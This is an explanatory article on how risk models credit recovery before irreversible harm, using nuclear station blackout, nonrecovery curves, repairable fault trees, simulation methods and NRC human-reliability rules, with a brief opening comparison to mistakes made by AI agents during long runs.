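# Crediting recovery in time-dependent risk models, from nuclear power plants to AI agents

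## What are a recovery transition and a nonrecovery curve?

Recovery credit is the reduction in a model's calculated risk that accounts for the chance that someone will fix a failure before it causes irreversible harm. Nuclear engineers have used the idea for decades, and their standard example is a reactor that loses electrical power.

A reactor normally draws power from the grid to run its safety equipment. If the grid connection fails, the reactor shuts down, but its fuel keeps giving off heat, and most of the systems that carry the heat away need alternating current (AC). Diesel generators on the site should then start and feed the safety buses, the circuits that supply this equipment. If the generators fail as well, the plant still has steam-driven pumps and batteries for valves and instruments, but these last only for a limited time (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission [NRC], *Reevaluation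 of Station Blackout Risk at Nuclear Power Plants*, 2005). Once they give out, cooling stops, and the core eventually overheats unless AC power returns first.

A loss of offsite power (LOOP) is the simultaneous loss of power to all of a reactor unit's safety buses, so that all its emergency generators must start. A station blackout is a LOOP together with failure of the onsite emergency AC system. Both definitions come from Johnson and Ma (2024), *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events 2023 Update*, one of a series of reports that Idaho National Laboratory prepares for the NRC. They counted 32 LOOPs in about 1,362 years of reactor operation between 2009 and 2023, or 0.0235 a year, which is one for every 43 years that a reactor runs. A blackout by these definitions is not yet an accident with consequences, but there is limited time to restore power before it becomes one.

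The same question arises for an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out a long series of actions. During a run of several hours, the agent may make a mistake that it or someone else undoes before anyone suffers a loss. A risk estimate is too high if it counts every mistake as harm, and too low if it assumes that every mistake is fixed in time.

### Trees, and a way back

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model that lists the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimates how often each would occur. NRC's *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (2003) describes one layer of modelling for how systems and operators respond to the event that starts an accident, and another for which component failures would defeat that response.

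An event tree represents the response. It begins with an initiating event and branches at each system that could help, according to whether the system works. The NRC glossary of risk terms gives the example of a parachute jump, in which the main chute may or may not open, and if it doesn't, the reserve chute may or may not open. That gives three paths, one of them fatal. For the reactor, the initiating event is the loss of the grid, and the tree branches on whether the generators work, whether the steam-driven pumps work, and whether power returns. An analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along a path to get the frequency of that path. The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage.

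A fault tree works in the other direction. It starts from one failure, such as "no power from the emergency generators", and traces it down through AND and OR gates to the broken parts and human errors that could combine to produce it. Only the combination matters in an ordinary fault tree, but a dynamic fault tree adds gates that depend on order and timing (Monti, D'Argenio and Budde, 2019, *A compositional semantics for Repairable Fault Trees with general distributions*). For example, a backup generator is useless if the switch that connects it breaks before the grid fails, but the power stays on if the switch jams after making the connection.

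A recovery transition is a move in the model from a failed or degraded state to a safe or working one. Without recovery transitions, failures only accumulate. The smallest useful model of the blackout has three states (blackout, power restored and core damage) and two transitions, one from blackout to each of the other states. The transition to "power restored" is the recovery transition.

Gates behave differently once a model contains such arrows. An AND gate fails when all its inputs have failed and, according to Monti and colleagues, stops failing as soon as one input comes back. A blackout is an AND of this kind, with the grid and the onsite generators as its inputs, so restoring either one would end it. An OR gate stays failed until every failed input is working again. Modellers use an element called a repair box to handle the complications that arise when one crew has several parts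 to fix.

### The recovery time and its curve

Let $R$ be the recovery time, meaning the time from the loss of a function until somebody or something restores it. Nobody knows $R$ in advance, so a model treats it as a random quantity. Its cumulative distribution is

$$G(t) = P(R \le t),$$

the probability that the function is back by time $t$. The nonrecovery curve is what remains, $1 - G(t)$, the probability that the function is still missing at time $t$. It starts at 1 and falls. For losses of offsite power that began with trouble on the wider grid, Johnson and Ma put the curve at 0.60 after one hour and 0.22 after four. For losses that severe weather caused, their values are 0.82 and 0.59.

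The recovery rate describes the same information from the point of view of someone who is still waiting. It is the chance of recovery per unit of time, given that recovery has not happened yet. If $g(t)$ is the probability density of $R$, then

$$r(t) = \frac{g(t)}{1 - G(t)}, \qquad 1 - G(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t r(s)\,ds\right).$$

When the rate is a constant $r$, the integral is $rt$ and the nonrecovery curve is the exponential $e^{-rt}$. The same fraction of the remaining outages then ends each hour. An outage that has already lasted ten hours is therefore as likely to end in the next hour as one that has just begun.

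Power outages become less likely to end in the next hour as they go on. The weather curve implies that about 13 percent of the outages still unresolved after one hour end during the second hour, but only about 4 percent of those unresolved after twelve hours end during the thirteenth. This falling rate gives the curve a long tail. The median recovery time for weather-related losses is 6.2 hours, but Johnson and Ma report a mean above 44 hours, because a few very long outages pull it up. An exponential curve with the same median would leave about 7 percent of outages unresolved after a day, compared with 25 percent on the fitted curve.

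A mixture of easy and hard outages is enough to make the recovery rate fall over time, though repair crews may also tire or run out of ideas. Suppose half of all outages end at a constant rate of 1 per hour and the other half at a constant rate of 0.1 per hour, and nobody can tell at the start which kind they are facing. The average rate starts at 0.55 per hour. Six hours later, nearly all the easy outages are over and the average rate has dropped to about 0.10 per hour. The average falls even though no individual outage has become harder to fix, because almost all the outages still in progress are hard ones.

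Many fault-tree methods translate the tree into a Markov model in which every delay is exponential, and therefore memoryless. Monti and colleagues object that these methods cannot correctly represent human response times, among other things, because these typically follow distributions with memory, such as the lognormal or the Weibull.

The error can be large if the blackout begins late. Suppose a storm takes out the grid, the generators run for twelve hours and then fail, and the plant can last four more hours. If the recovery rate were constant, the first twelve hours would not affect the chance of getting grid power back in those four. But on the weather curve, the chance that the grid stays down for the first four hours of an outage is 59 percent, while the chance that a grid still down at hour twelve will also be down at hour sixteen is about 86 percent. An analyst who applied the 59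 percent figure to the late blackout would credit recoveries that mostly occur in outages that end before hour twelve.

### Repair, recovery, and repair that comes too late

The NRC glossary defines repair as restoring a function by correcting the cause of the failure, and recovery as restoring it in some other way. It treats using one word for the other as a mistake. According to the engineering standard that the glossary quotes, analysts generally model repair from actuarial data and recovery with human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to carry out a task correctly.

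For calculating harm a broader usage is more convenient, because a cooling pump runs equally well on power from a mended line or from a different one. Recovery here therefore means restoring a lost function by any route, including an alternative source, and repair is the special case of fixing the item that failed. Nuclear outage records already fit the broader sense. Johnson and Ma define the actual restoration time as ending when offsite power reaches a safety bus from the first available source, whether or not anyone has yet mended the original fault. (Their curves use a closely related time, the point at which power could have been back.)

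The more important distinction is between restoring a function before harm and repairing a system after it. Suppose the core suffers damage at hour four and the grid returns at hour five. Neither the return of power nor any later cleanup of the plant changes the probability of core damage.

To calculate the probability of a harm in a model with recovery transitions, the analyst has to make the harmful state absorbing, meaning that no arrow leaves it. If an arrow leads out of the core damage state and the analyst calculates the share of time the plant spends damaged, faster repair will improve the result without preventing any accidents. That calculation concerns availability, the chance that a system is working at a given moment. Repair after the harm does not improve reliability, which is the chance that the system performs without failure throughout a specified period.

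Recovery that comes too late to prevent one harm may still help prevent another. Power that returns at hour five might help prevent a release of radioactive material at hour ten, so a model of releases could credit it. The credit for recovery therefore has to be worked out separately for each harm.

### The three inputs

An analyst who wants to take recovery credit needs to know how often the failure occurs, how long the time window is, and what the nonrecovery curve looks like. The time window, which nuclear sources also call the critical time, is the time between losing a function and irreversible harm. If failures occur with frequency $f$, the window has a fixed length $w$ and the recovery clock starts with the failure, then

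$$\text{frequency of harm} = f \times \bigl(1 - G(w)\bigr).$$

With no credit the answer would be $f$. The credit is the difference, $f \times G(w)$.

American regulation uses these quantities. The federal station blackout rule, as published by FindLaw, requires each plant to be able to withstand and recover from a blackout of a specified duration. That duration must account for the expected frequency of losing offsite power, the probable time needed to restore it, and the redundancy and reliability of the onsite power sources. In its 2005 reevaluation, the NRC used loss frequencies and nonrecovery curves in risk models of all 103 commercial reactors then operating in the United States.

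Suppose a hypothetical reactor has one blackout per 10,000 years of operation, its core survives four hours without AC power, and power returns at a constant rate of 0.5 per hour, for an average wait of two hours. The probability that power is still out after four hours is $e^{-0.5 \times 4} = e^{-2}$, or about 0.135. The calculated frequency of core damage is then about 1.35 per 100,000 years, compared with 10 in a model without recovery. Crediting recovery therefore lowers the calculated risk by about 86 percent.

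The result depends heavily on the rate and the window, which enter the formula only as a product. If the true rate were 0.25, the nonrecovery probability would be 0.37 instead of 0.135, and a two-hour window with the original rate would give the same 0.37. Uncertainty about the window matters even when the average is right. If the window is exponentially distributed with a mean of four hours, harm occurs before recovery with probability $0.25/(0.25 + 0.5)$, or one third, because the short windows add more risk than the long ones remove.

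The constant rate also overstates the benefit of extra time. In the example, larger batteries that extended the window from four hours to eight would cut the nonrecovery probability from 0.135 to 0.018, or by 86 percent. On the curve that Johnson and Ma fitted to weather-related losses, the same four extra hours cut the probability from 0.59 to 0.45, or by less than a quarter.

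## How does repair change a dynamic fault tree?

A nonrecovery curve models a lost function as a single item with a single recovery time. Many systems lose a function only when several components are down together, and a crew may still be repairing one of them when the next one fails. A repairable fault tree models the components separately, so the calculation accounts for whether a repair finishes before the next failure.

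In this example, a system has two pumps and fails only when both are down. Each pump fails at a constant rate $\lambda = 0.01$ per hour, so its mean life is 100 hours. The model has three states: both pumps working, one working, and none working.

Without repair, the number of working pumps can only fall. While both pumps work, failures occur at a rate of $2\lambda = 0.02$ per hour, so the first failure takes 50 hours on average. The remaining pump lasts another 100 hours on average, so the mean time until both have failed is 150 hours.

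Now let a crew mend a single broken pump at a rate $\mu = 0.1$ per hour, or ten hours on average. Write $T_2$ for the mean time to system failure starting with both pumps working, and $T_1$ for the same thing starting with one. Then

$$T_2 = \frac{1}{2\lambda} + T_1, \qquad T_1 = \frac{1}{\lambda+\mu} + \frac{\mu}{\lambda+\mu}\,T_2.$$

The second equation contains the recovery transition. A stay in the one-pump state lasts about nine hours and ends in a repair ten times out of eleven, which puts the system back at the start. Solving the pair gives

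$$T_2 = \frac{3\lambda+\mu}{2\lambda^2} = \frac{0.13}{0.0002} = 650 \text{ hours}.$$

Counting visits to the one-pump state is an easy way to check this. One visit in eleven ends in system failure, so the system makes eleven visits on average before it fails. Each round lasts about 59 hours, 50 with both pumps working and nine with one.

The mean time to failure overstates how much repair helps over a short mission. Repair lowers the chance of losing both pumps within 24 hours only from 4.6 percent to 2.5 percent, because a ten-hour repair often finishes too late to help. Over 100 hours, repair lowers the chance from 40 percent to 13 percent.

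### First failure and time spent failed

*Rare event simulation for non-Markovian repairable fault trees* (Budde, Biagi and colleagues, 2019) estimates both reliability and availability. Reliability depends on the mission time, the period the model covers. Given unlimited time, the two pumps will fail together with probability 1, no matter how good the repair crew is.

Availability also depends on what happens after the system has failed. Suppose one crew repairs one pump at a time, at a rate of 0.1 per hour. In the long run, both pumps are down 1.6 percent of the time. If an emergency team restores the first pump ten times as fast whenever both are down, this drops to about 0.17 percent. But the mean time to the first system failure is still 650 hours, and the chance of a failure within 100 hours is still 13 percent. If losing both pumps does irreversible harm, only reliability shows that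 the emergency team prevents none of it.

Ordinary fault tree software can account for some of the effects of repair. According to *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025), such tools commonly describe each repairable item by its unavailability $q$, the probability that it is down at a given time, and its failure frequency $w = \lambda(1-q)$. If each pump has its own repairer, $q$ settles at 1/11 and the pair fails at a rate of $2qw$, or once every 605 hours. When harm is irreversible, the system's failure frequency is more useful than its unavailability, because multiplying it by the mission time gives the expected number of system failures, which is an upper bound on the probability of at least one.

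*Basic Computations* also describes a model for hidden faults, which are found only by a periodic test. The time out of service includes both the wait for the test and the repair. With a daily test and faults equally likely at any time of day, the pumps' 650 hours fall to about 360. A repair rate measured from when the crew starts work would leave out the wait.

### What each gate does when a component comes back

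Monti and colleagues give every gate a rule for failing and a rule for recovering.

| Gate | Fails when | Recovers when |
|---|---|---|
| AND | all inputs are down | any one input works again |
| OR | any input is down | all inputs work again |
| Voting, *k* of *n* | at least *k* inputs are down | at most *k* − 1 inputs are still down |
| Priority-AND | inputs fail in order from left to right | the last input works again |
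| Spare | the primary is down and no spare is free | the primary works again or a spare comes free |
| Functional dependency | the trigger fails, which cuts off its dependents | the trigger works again |

Under the priority-AND rule, a failed gate stays failed until its right input is repaired, even if its left input is repaired first. Suppose the left input is the switch that connects a backup generator and the right input is the grid. If the switch breaks and the grid then fails, the gate fails. Mending the switch would let the generator take over, but the gate stays failed until the grid returns. A modeller who wants credit for mending the switch has to represent that recovery in the tree another way. If the grid fails while the switch still works, the gate can't fail until the grid has come back, even if the switch then breaks.

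Authors disagree about what a priority-AND gate should do when both inputs fail at the same instant, as can happen when the loss of one power bus disables both. Monti and colleagues count this as a failure. Of the other authors they cite, some require a strict left-to-right order, some forbid the construction and some leave the result undetermined.

Repair can also create a new kind of conflict at spare gates. Several gates can share a spare, and without repair, a spare that is broken or in use never becomes available again. With repair, a broken spare can return to service, and a gate releases its spare when its primary works again. Two gates may both be waiting when a spare becomes available, and the modeller has to specify which one gets it.

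Functional dependency has the largest effect on recovery times. Suppose a power bus feeds four computers and one crew needs ten hours on average for each repair. Under the rule in the table, the computers are only inaccessible while the bus is down, so all four return with it after ten hours on average. In some earlier work that Monti and colleagues cite, the dependent components fail too. The crew then has five repairs to make, and the last computer returns after fifty hours on average. The right version depends on whether losing the bus damages the computers, which a functional dependency gate in a tree diagram doesn't show.

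These choices vary even when nothing is repairable. *One Net Fits All* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2018) compares existing interpretations of dynamic fault trees and traces the differences to how failures propagate, when functional dependencies take effect and how a model resolves undetermined cases. It warns that slightly different interpretations can produce significantly different reliability figures. It leaves out repair because repair complicates the semantics.

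### One crew and a queue

Dynamic fault trees allowed some repair before repair boxes existed, but each component recovered independently, as if it had its own technician. Daniele Codetta-Raiteri and his co-authors introduced the repair box to represent something closer to a real maintenance department. In Bobbio and Codetta Raiteri (2004), *Parametric Fault Trees with Dynamic Gates and Repair Boxes*, the modeller attaches a box to an event, and when that event occurs, repair starts on all the failed components. The choice of event matters. If the box for the two pumps is attached to the system failure, repair of the first broken pump doesn't start until the second one breaks, and the mean time to system failure returns to 150 hours.

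The repair box in Monti and colleagues' version has a single repairer, who works on one component at a time. A policy determines which component the repairer works on next: the one that failed first, the one with the highest priority, or one chosen at random. The repairer finishes the current repair before starting another, even if the next one has higher priority.

Suppose a pump takes ten hours to repair and a valve takes two. One pump breaks at noon, another at 12:30 p.m. and the valve at 1 p.m. Under first come, first served, the crew finishes the first pump at 10 p.m., the second at 8 a.m. and the valve at 10 a.m., 21 hours after it broke. If the valve has priority over the second pump, it works again at midnight, after 11 hours. Choosing between them at random makes the two results equally likely. If the valve had broken alone, the repair would have taken two hours, so a nonrecovery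 curve fitted to isolated valve failures would badly overstate recovery after a storm or an earthquake that breaks many things at once.

A shared crew makes repairs dependent even when the breakdowns are independent. With one crew for the two pumps, each pump is down 9.8 percent of the time. If their downtimes were independent, both would be down 0.97 percent of the time. The true figure is the 1.6 percent given earlier, because a pump that breaks while the crew is busy has to wait.

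The dependence doesn't affect the first system failure in this example, because the crew never has more than one pump to repair until both are down. It does affect a system with three pumps where one is enough. The mean time to losing all three is about 4,680 hours if each broken pump has its own repairer, and about 2,520 hours if one crew repairs them all.

In *Repairable Fault Tree for the automatic evaluation of repair policies*, Codetta Raiteri and Franceschinis (2004) proposed the repairable tree as a way for designers to compare repair policies. In *Non deterministic Repairable Fault Trees for computing optimal repair strategy*, Beccuti, Codetta-Raiteri and colleagues leave the policy open and search for the best one, which turns the tree into a Markov decision process, a model that includes choices as well as chance. The resulting risk figure assumes that the repair crew follows the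 optimal strategy, so crediting it in a risk assessment would need evidence that the actual crew does.

### Why cut sets are no longer enough

A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of component failures that causes the top event, the system failure at the root of the tree. The two-pump system has one minimal cut set, the failure of both pumps. Without repair, an analyst can correctly calculate the probability of the top event by multiplying the probabilities that each pump fails during the mission.

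With repair, whether the system fails depends on whether the two pumps' outages ever overlap, and a list of failed components doesn't contain that information. The correct probability of system failure over a 100-hour mission is 13 percent. Multiplying the pumps' probabilities of failing at some point in the mission gives 40 percent, because it counts missions where one pump was repaired before the other failed. Multiplying their probabilities of being down at hour 100 gives about 0.8 percent if each has its own repairer, because it leaves out system failures that ended earlier.

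*Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which the cut set omits most of the sequence that leads to failure. An uninterruptible power supply needs a new battery every 9.8 to 12 time units, and the replacement takes at most 0.1. The grid first fails between times 12.1 and 20. The system fails if the grid goes down during a replacement. The first replacement is always over before the grid can fail, so the shortest path to system failure is one complete replacement, the start of another and then a grid failure. The cut set contains only the power supply and the grid.

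Repair also introduces cycles. In the equations for the two pumps, $T_2$ depends on $T_1$ and $T_1$ on $T_2$, because the system can move between the two states any number of times. Since there is no finite list of sequences to add up, the analyst has to define the states and transitions, then either solve for all the states together or simulate.

The number of states grows quickly. Ten components that are either up or down have 1,024 combinations. Under a first-come-first-served repair policy, each state must also record the order in which the failed components broke, which raises the count to nearly ten million. The largest railway example in Budde and colleagues' paper has 42 tree nodes and about $7 \times 10^{73}$ states.

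One remedy is to use a state model only where it is needed. Tolo and Andrews (2025), in *Modelling complexity in system safety*, group the components that influence each other, for example through a shared load or joint maintenance, and calculate each group's joint probabilities with a Markov model or a Petri net (a diagram of tokens moving between conditions). For the two pumps with one crew, these are 82 percent for both working, 8.2 percent for each pump being the only one down, and 1.6 percent for both down. The analyst uses these figures in an ordinary fault tree calculation in place of separate probabilities. This saves a lot of work if the groups are small, but with a crew that serves the whole plant, everything it repairs would fall into one group. Joint probabilities at a given moment are still a form of unavailability, so an analyst of irreversible harm needs joint frequencies,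 and Tolo and Andrews say the same principle extends to them.

### Repair times and constant rates

Markov solutions need constant rates, but Monti and colleagues object to using them for human response times, as discussed earlier for long outages. Constant rates are just as much of a problem over short windows, because they credit recovery from the first minute, before people have had time to notice the fault, work out what it is and reach the equipment.

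If harm follows two hours after the loss, an exponential model with a mean repair time of ten hours credits recovery in 18 percent of cases. A lognormal model with the same mean and a standard deviation of about 5.3 hours credits it in about 0.15 percent. With a window of 20 hours, the exponential model instead understates recovery, leaving 13.5 percent of cases unrecovered compared with 5 percent for the lognormal.

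The shape of the repair-time distribution doesn't always matter this much. If every pump repair took exactly ten hours, the mean time to losing both pumps would be 625 hours instead of 650. Each pump fails only about once in 100 hours, so the second is unlikely to fail during a ten-hour repair, and the spread of repair times around their mean makes little difference. The spread matters much more when a repair has to meet a fixed deadline of a few hours.

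### Components with clocks

Monti and colleagues avoid constant rates by translating each element of the tree into an input/output stochastic automaton, a small state machine with random timers. The modeller can give a timer any continuous distribution of positive times. All timers count down at the same speed, and a timer that reaches zero can trigger a transition and send a signal to other automata.

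A pump has one timer for failure and one for repair. When the failure timer runs out, the pump's state changes to broken, and the gates above it update at once. An idle repair box responds with a signal to start work, and the simulator draws a repair time only after that signal. When the repair timer runs out, the pump is working again, the box is free and the simulator draws a new failure time. The modeller does not have to specify how long a component waits for the crew, because this follows from the order of events.

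Drawing a fresh failure time assumes that repair leaves the pump as good as new. This causes no error for a component with a constant failure rate, because an old one is no more likely to fail than a new one. But it overstates the reliability of a component that wears out and is only partly restored by repair. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) lists perfect repair as an assumption of the ordinary renewal process, and points to the generalized renewal process of Kijima and Sumita (1986), which also covers partial repairs and repairs that improve on the original.

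Simulation needs a model whose behavior is fully determined by probabilities, so when several signals occur at the same instant, the result must not depend on which one the program handles first. Monti and colleagues prove this for trees made of basic components, repair boxes, and AND, OR and priority-AND gates. The proof extends to voting and functional dependency gates because combinations of the simpler gates can replace them. They could not find a similar proof for spare gates, so they checked several configurations automatically.

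### Simulating failures that almost never happen

Plain Monte Carlo simulation estimates the probability of system failure by running the model many times and counting the failures. Estimating a probability $p$ to within 10 percent of its value at 95 percent confidence takes about $384/p$ runs, where 384 is $(1.96/0.1)^2$. Budde and colleagues point out that a probability of $10^{-8}$ would take more than 38 billion runs. Repair increases the number further, because in most runs it restores failed components before the whole system fails.

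They use importance splitting, which divides the path to system failure into levels and estimates the chance of getting from each level to the next. In one illustration, two of five runs reach the first level, three of five runs from there reach the second, and two of five from there end in failure, so the estimated probability of failure is $\tfrac{2}{5} \times \tfrac{3}{5} \times \tfrac{2}{5} = 0.096$. A related algorithm, RESTART, copies a run each time it reaches a higher level and drops most of the copies that fall back to a lower level, as they do after a repair.

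The method depends on a good measure of how close a state is to failure, which Budde and colleagues derive from the tree. For an AND gate, they add up each input's progress towards failure, and for an OR gate, they use the progress of the input that is furthest along. For a priority-AND gate, they subtract the right input's progress if that input failed first, because the gate is then further from failing.

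They tested this on seven families of trees: two synthetic, two based on textbook computer systems, and three based on railway signalling cabinets. One synthetic family joins two voting gates under an AND gate, with a single repairer and repair times spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.95 time units. They ran each method ten times at each level of redundancy. The table compares plain simulation with RESTART at two copies per level.

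| Estimated unavailability | Time per run | Plain simulation: usable results, mean interval width | RESTART: usable results, mean interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.5 \times 10^{-4}$ | 5 minutes | 10 of 10, $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | 10 of 10, $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| $1.9 \times 10^{-5}$ | 30 minutes | 10 of 10, $9.6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 10 of 10, $5.1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| $4.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 hours | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10, $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$ |

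Elsewhere, too, plain simulation was competitive with splitting while failures were fairly common but did worse once unavailability fell below about $10^{-5}$. But no single setting of the splitting algorithms was best for every tree, and one automatic method for choosing the settings produced no usable interval in any of the reliability experiments.

The original trees had constant rates and no repair. Budde and colleagues added the repair boxes and changed the distributions to test the method, so these figures are not evidence of how fast repairs happen in practice. The tests showed that a computer can handle general repair times in a large tree if someone supplies those times.

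Their measure of closeness depends only on which components are down and the order in which they failed. Dengler and colleagues added the time left on each timer. They also extended the Modest Toolset, a collection of modelling and simulation programs, to read repairable trees with every gate except the spare. Their test tree fails only after seven component failures and three repairs in the right order within 1,248 time units. A reference run of more than 318 million plain simulations estimated the probability at about $5.2 \times 10^{-7}$. In half an hour, plain simulation gave $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$ with a margin of $3.6 \times 10^{-7}$ either way, so the interval included zero. The best version of the new method gave $4.3 \times 10^{-7}$ with a margin of $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$. Dengler and colleagues designed the tree to show the method's strengths, with only four components and uniform distributions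 throughout, and they acknowledge that the comparison uses a kind of confidence interval known to be unsound.

Dengler and colleagues also conclude that splitting can't reliably handle failures that depend on heavy tails. This limit matters for recovery times in particular. Splitting needs intermediate steps at which to copy a promising run, but a simulator draws a repair time in a single step, so there is nothing to copy on the way to a three-day repair. The nonrecovery curve for weather-related grid losses has a heavy tail, with a mean seven times its median. For such failures, Dengler and colleagues suggest changing the distributions and correcting for the change afterwards, or using analytical methods.

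## What must be shown before a nuclear risk assessment may credit recovery?

A nonrecovery curve fitted to past outages applies to a new accident only if people could again take the actions that ended those outages. Much of the work of restoring offsite power is outside the plant's control, so analysts rely on outage records. For most other recovery actions, they must argue that a particular crew could complete the action in time.

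The American consensus standard for these models is ASME/ANS's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024), which two engineering societies issued to replace a 2022 edition. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) summarizes the standard's conditions for recovery credit without specifying an edition. The agency's analysts use this handbook to estimate how much a real event or equipment fault raised the chance of core damage.

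The analyst must show that the recovery action is plausible and feasible in the scenario where the model uses it. Procedures, training, cues and staff must be available. The probability assigned to the action must reflect the conditions of that scenario and account for any dependence on other human actions in the same accident sequence. The table condenses the NRC's detailed questions about these requirements.

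| Condition | What the analyst has to show |
|---|---|
| Cue | An alarm or reading tells the crew what needs recovering, clearly and early enough |
| Time | The crew can diagnose the fault, fix it, restart the system and restore cooling before the water drops below the top of the core |
| Procedure and training | Written guidance covers the action, and the crew trains for it often enough |
| Staff | Enough people with the right skills are on site |
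| Access | Heat, flooding, radiation, chemicals or weather will not keep them from the equipment |
| Equipment | Tools, spare parts, lighting and communications are at hand |
| Support systems | The recovered equipment will have the power and cooling it needs, despite the other failures in the sequence |
| Probability | Operating data or human reliability analysis supports the number |

In general, a recovery that fails any of the practical conditions, such as having spare parts available, gets no credit rather than a lower probability of success. The NRC allows exceptions when the action is simple enough for any skilled worker to do without a procedure, or when the exact fault is known and easy to fix, but the analyst must document the reason.

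Some of these conditions depend on when the accident happens. Staffing varies with the hour and the day of the week, and the full emergency organization should be active an hour after the plant declares an alert. A recovery that needs an electrician within twenty minutes therefore depends on who is on shift. The time limit for a recovery may also come before core damage, for example if pressure in the reactor vessel rises too high for a repaired pump to inject water.

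### Why repair gets less credit

Most plant models omit repair, except for repair of the emergency diesel generators. The NRC explains that there is usually too little time for repair before core damage, emergency procedures don't cover it, and spare parts may be missing. Procedures also generally direct operators to try alternative equipment first.

The NRC also tells analysts not to use human reliability methods to estimate the chance of a successful repair when they don't know what broke. A pump that fails to start might need a new fuse or a new motor, and analysts can't determine which by studying the crew. For diesel generators, the models use repair data from across the industry, which must include the times of each failure and recovery.

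After a real failure, the analyst knows the cause and can estimate a repair probability for that fault, using the actual repair as evidence. The NRC asks how long the repair took, what went wrong, and what basis the analyst has for assuming the crew could have done it faster in an emergency.

The analyst also has to include the chance that a repairable failure would, with worse luck, have been beyond repair. Suppose an operator notices an oil leak and stops a pump before it destroys itself. The leak is repairable, but the pump might not have been if the operator had arrived later.

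NRC works through an example in which a motor-driven pump has failed to start. The analyst gives the crew a 0.1 probability of failing to repair it. A repaired pump can still fail to restart, with the ordinary probability of 0.002. Without credit, the probability that this pump is unavailable is 1. With credit it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)(1 - 0.002) \approx 0.102.$$

Restart failure adds little here. If the crew's chance of failing were also 0.002, restart failure would double the total.

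The example has a separate branch for common cause, the possibility that whatever stopped this pump has stopped the others too. Since one pump has already failed, the analyst raises the common-cause probability from about 0.00008 to 0.01. Applying the same repair probability lowers it to 0.001. The NRC warns that using one repair probability in both branches may not be appropriate. A crew that finds every pump failed may be less likely to make a repair than a crew that finds only one failed.

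### Putting a number on a human response

People must realize that something is wrong before they can act to restore a function. A Sandia National Laboratories study for the NRC therefore treats diagnosis as a distinct phase of a recovery action. SPAR-H, a method that NRC analysts often use, also separates diagnosis from action in its calculation.

In SPAR-H, the analyst starts with a nominal error probability for each part of the response, diagnosis and action, and multiplies it by factors for eight influences: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of the controls, fitness for duty and work processes. The analyst then adds the two results to get the error probability for the whole response. The NRC cautions against counting the same problem twice, for example by raising both the complexity and procedures factors because the procedures are bad.

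Multiplying can give a "probability" above 1. If the nominal value is $N$ and the product of the factors is $F$, SPAR-H then uses

$$P = \frac{NF}{N(F-1)+1}.$$

With a nominal value of 0.01 and factors that multiply to 200, simple multiplication gives 2, while the formula gives about 0.67.

Another approach uses a time-reliability curve, which plots the probability that a crew has not yet responded against the time it has had. This is a nonrecovery curve for people. A crew that misunderstands the situation may never take the right action, however long it has, so the curve taken alone can make failure look almost impossible when the crew has enough time.

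NRC's newer method separates these two kinds of failure. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, describe it as a human reliability method built on a more general NRC framework. It divides a task into detecting cues, understanding them, deciding what to do, carrying out the decision and coordinating between teams. The analyst combines the chances of failure in these functions into one probability, $P_c$. A second probability, $P_t$, is the chance that the time required exceeds the time available. The overall probability of failure is

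$$P = 1 - (1 - P_c)(1 - P_t), \qquad P_t = P(T_{\text{required}} > T_{\text{available}}).$$

One NRC example, set in a confined space, compares a normal distribution of required time with a fixed limit of 60 seconds. If the required time averages 40 seconds with a standard deviation of 10, the limit is two standard deviations above the mean, so $P_t$ is about 0.023. If $P_c$ is 0.01, the overall probability of failure is about 0.033.

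Now suppose the limit is also uncertain, with an average of 60 seconds and a standard deviation of 10. If the two times are independent, the margin between them still averages 20 seconds, but its standard deviation is now about 14. $P_t$ rises to 0.079 and the overall probability to 0.088.

Doubling the fixed limit to 120 seconds reduces $P_t$ almost to zero, but the overall probability stays at 0.01 because the extra time doesn't change $P_c$ in this calculation. In practice, more time may give the crew a chance to notice a mistake. But the NRC points to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where operators had many hours and still made mistakes, so it recommends a minimum failure probability of $10^{-5}$ for any single human response, however much time there is. It expects typical values between 0.1 and $10^{-4}$. An analyst can justify a value as low as $10^{-6}$ only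 for a familiar, well-practiced response with ample time, many cues, a low workload and procedures that lead the crew to check its own work.

These results look more precise than their inputs, since a probability with two significant figures may depend heavily on judgment. For a related method that covers trained control-room crews, the NRC had a panel of experts estimate the error probabilities. It also funded Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine how analysts determine the time required and the time available, and the laboratory gathered experts' experience on good practices and limitations.

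### Successive mistakes by the same people

An accident sequence may contain several human actions, any of which could stop it. If each of three actions fails one time in 100 and the failures are independent, all three fail one time in a million. But the failures may well be dependent, because people who misunderstand the situation at the first action may still misunderstand it at the third.

At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stayed open even though new evidence of the problem appeared and different people arrived. The NRC uses this example to show how hard it is to abandon an initial explanation. Abandoning it is harder when feedback is missing or misleading, or when the accident looks like a familiar event.

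New information, a different location, a different crew or the passage of time can break the dependence between two human failures. The NRC notes that ten minutes may make no difference, while a change of shift may matter a great deal. SPAR-H takes its scale of dependence from an older method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The analyst considers whether the same people act, how close together the actions are in time and place, and whether new cues appear, and then assigns zero, low, moderate, high or complete dependence. In a newer procedure, according to the NRC, the analyst first checks how the two failures are related. If they are neither independent nor completely dependent, the analyst goes on to a quick or a detailed calculation.

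NRC guidance also recommends a floor of $10^{-5}$ for the joint probability that all the human actions in a sequence fail. In the three-action example, the floor raises the result from one in a million to one in 100,000. NRC staff consulted the guidance's writers and learned that they mainly wanted to make analysts consider dependence. So the floor is a precaution rather than an estimate from data on how often crews fail together.

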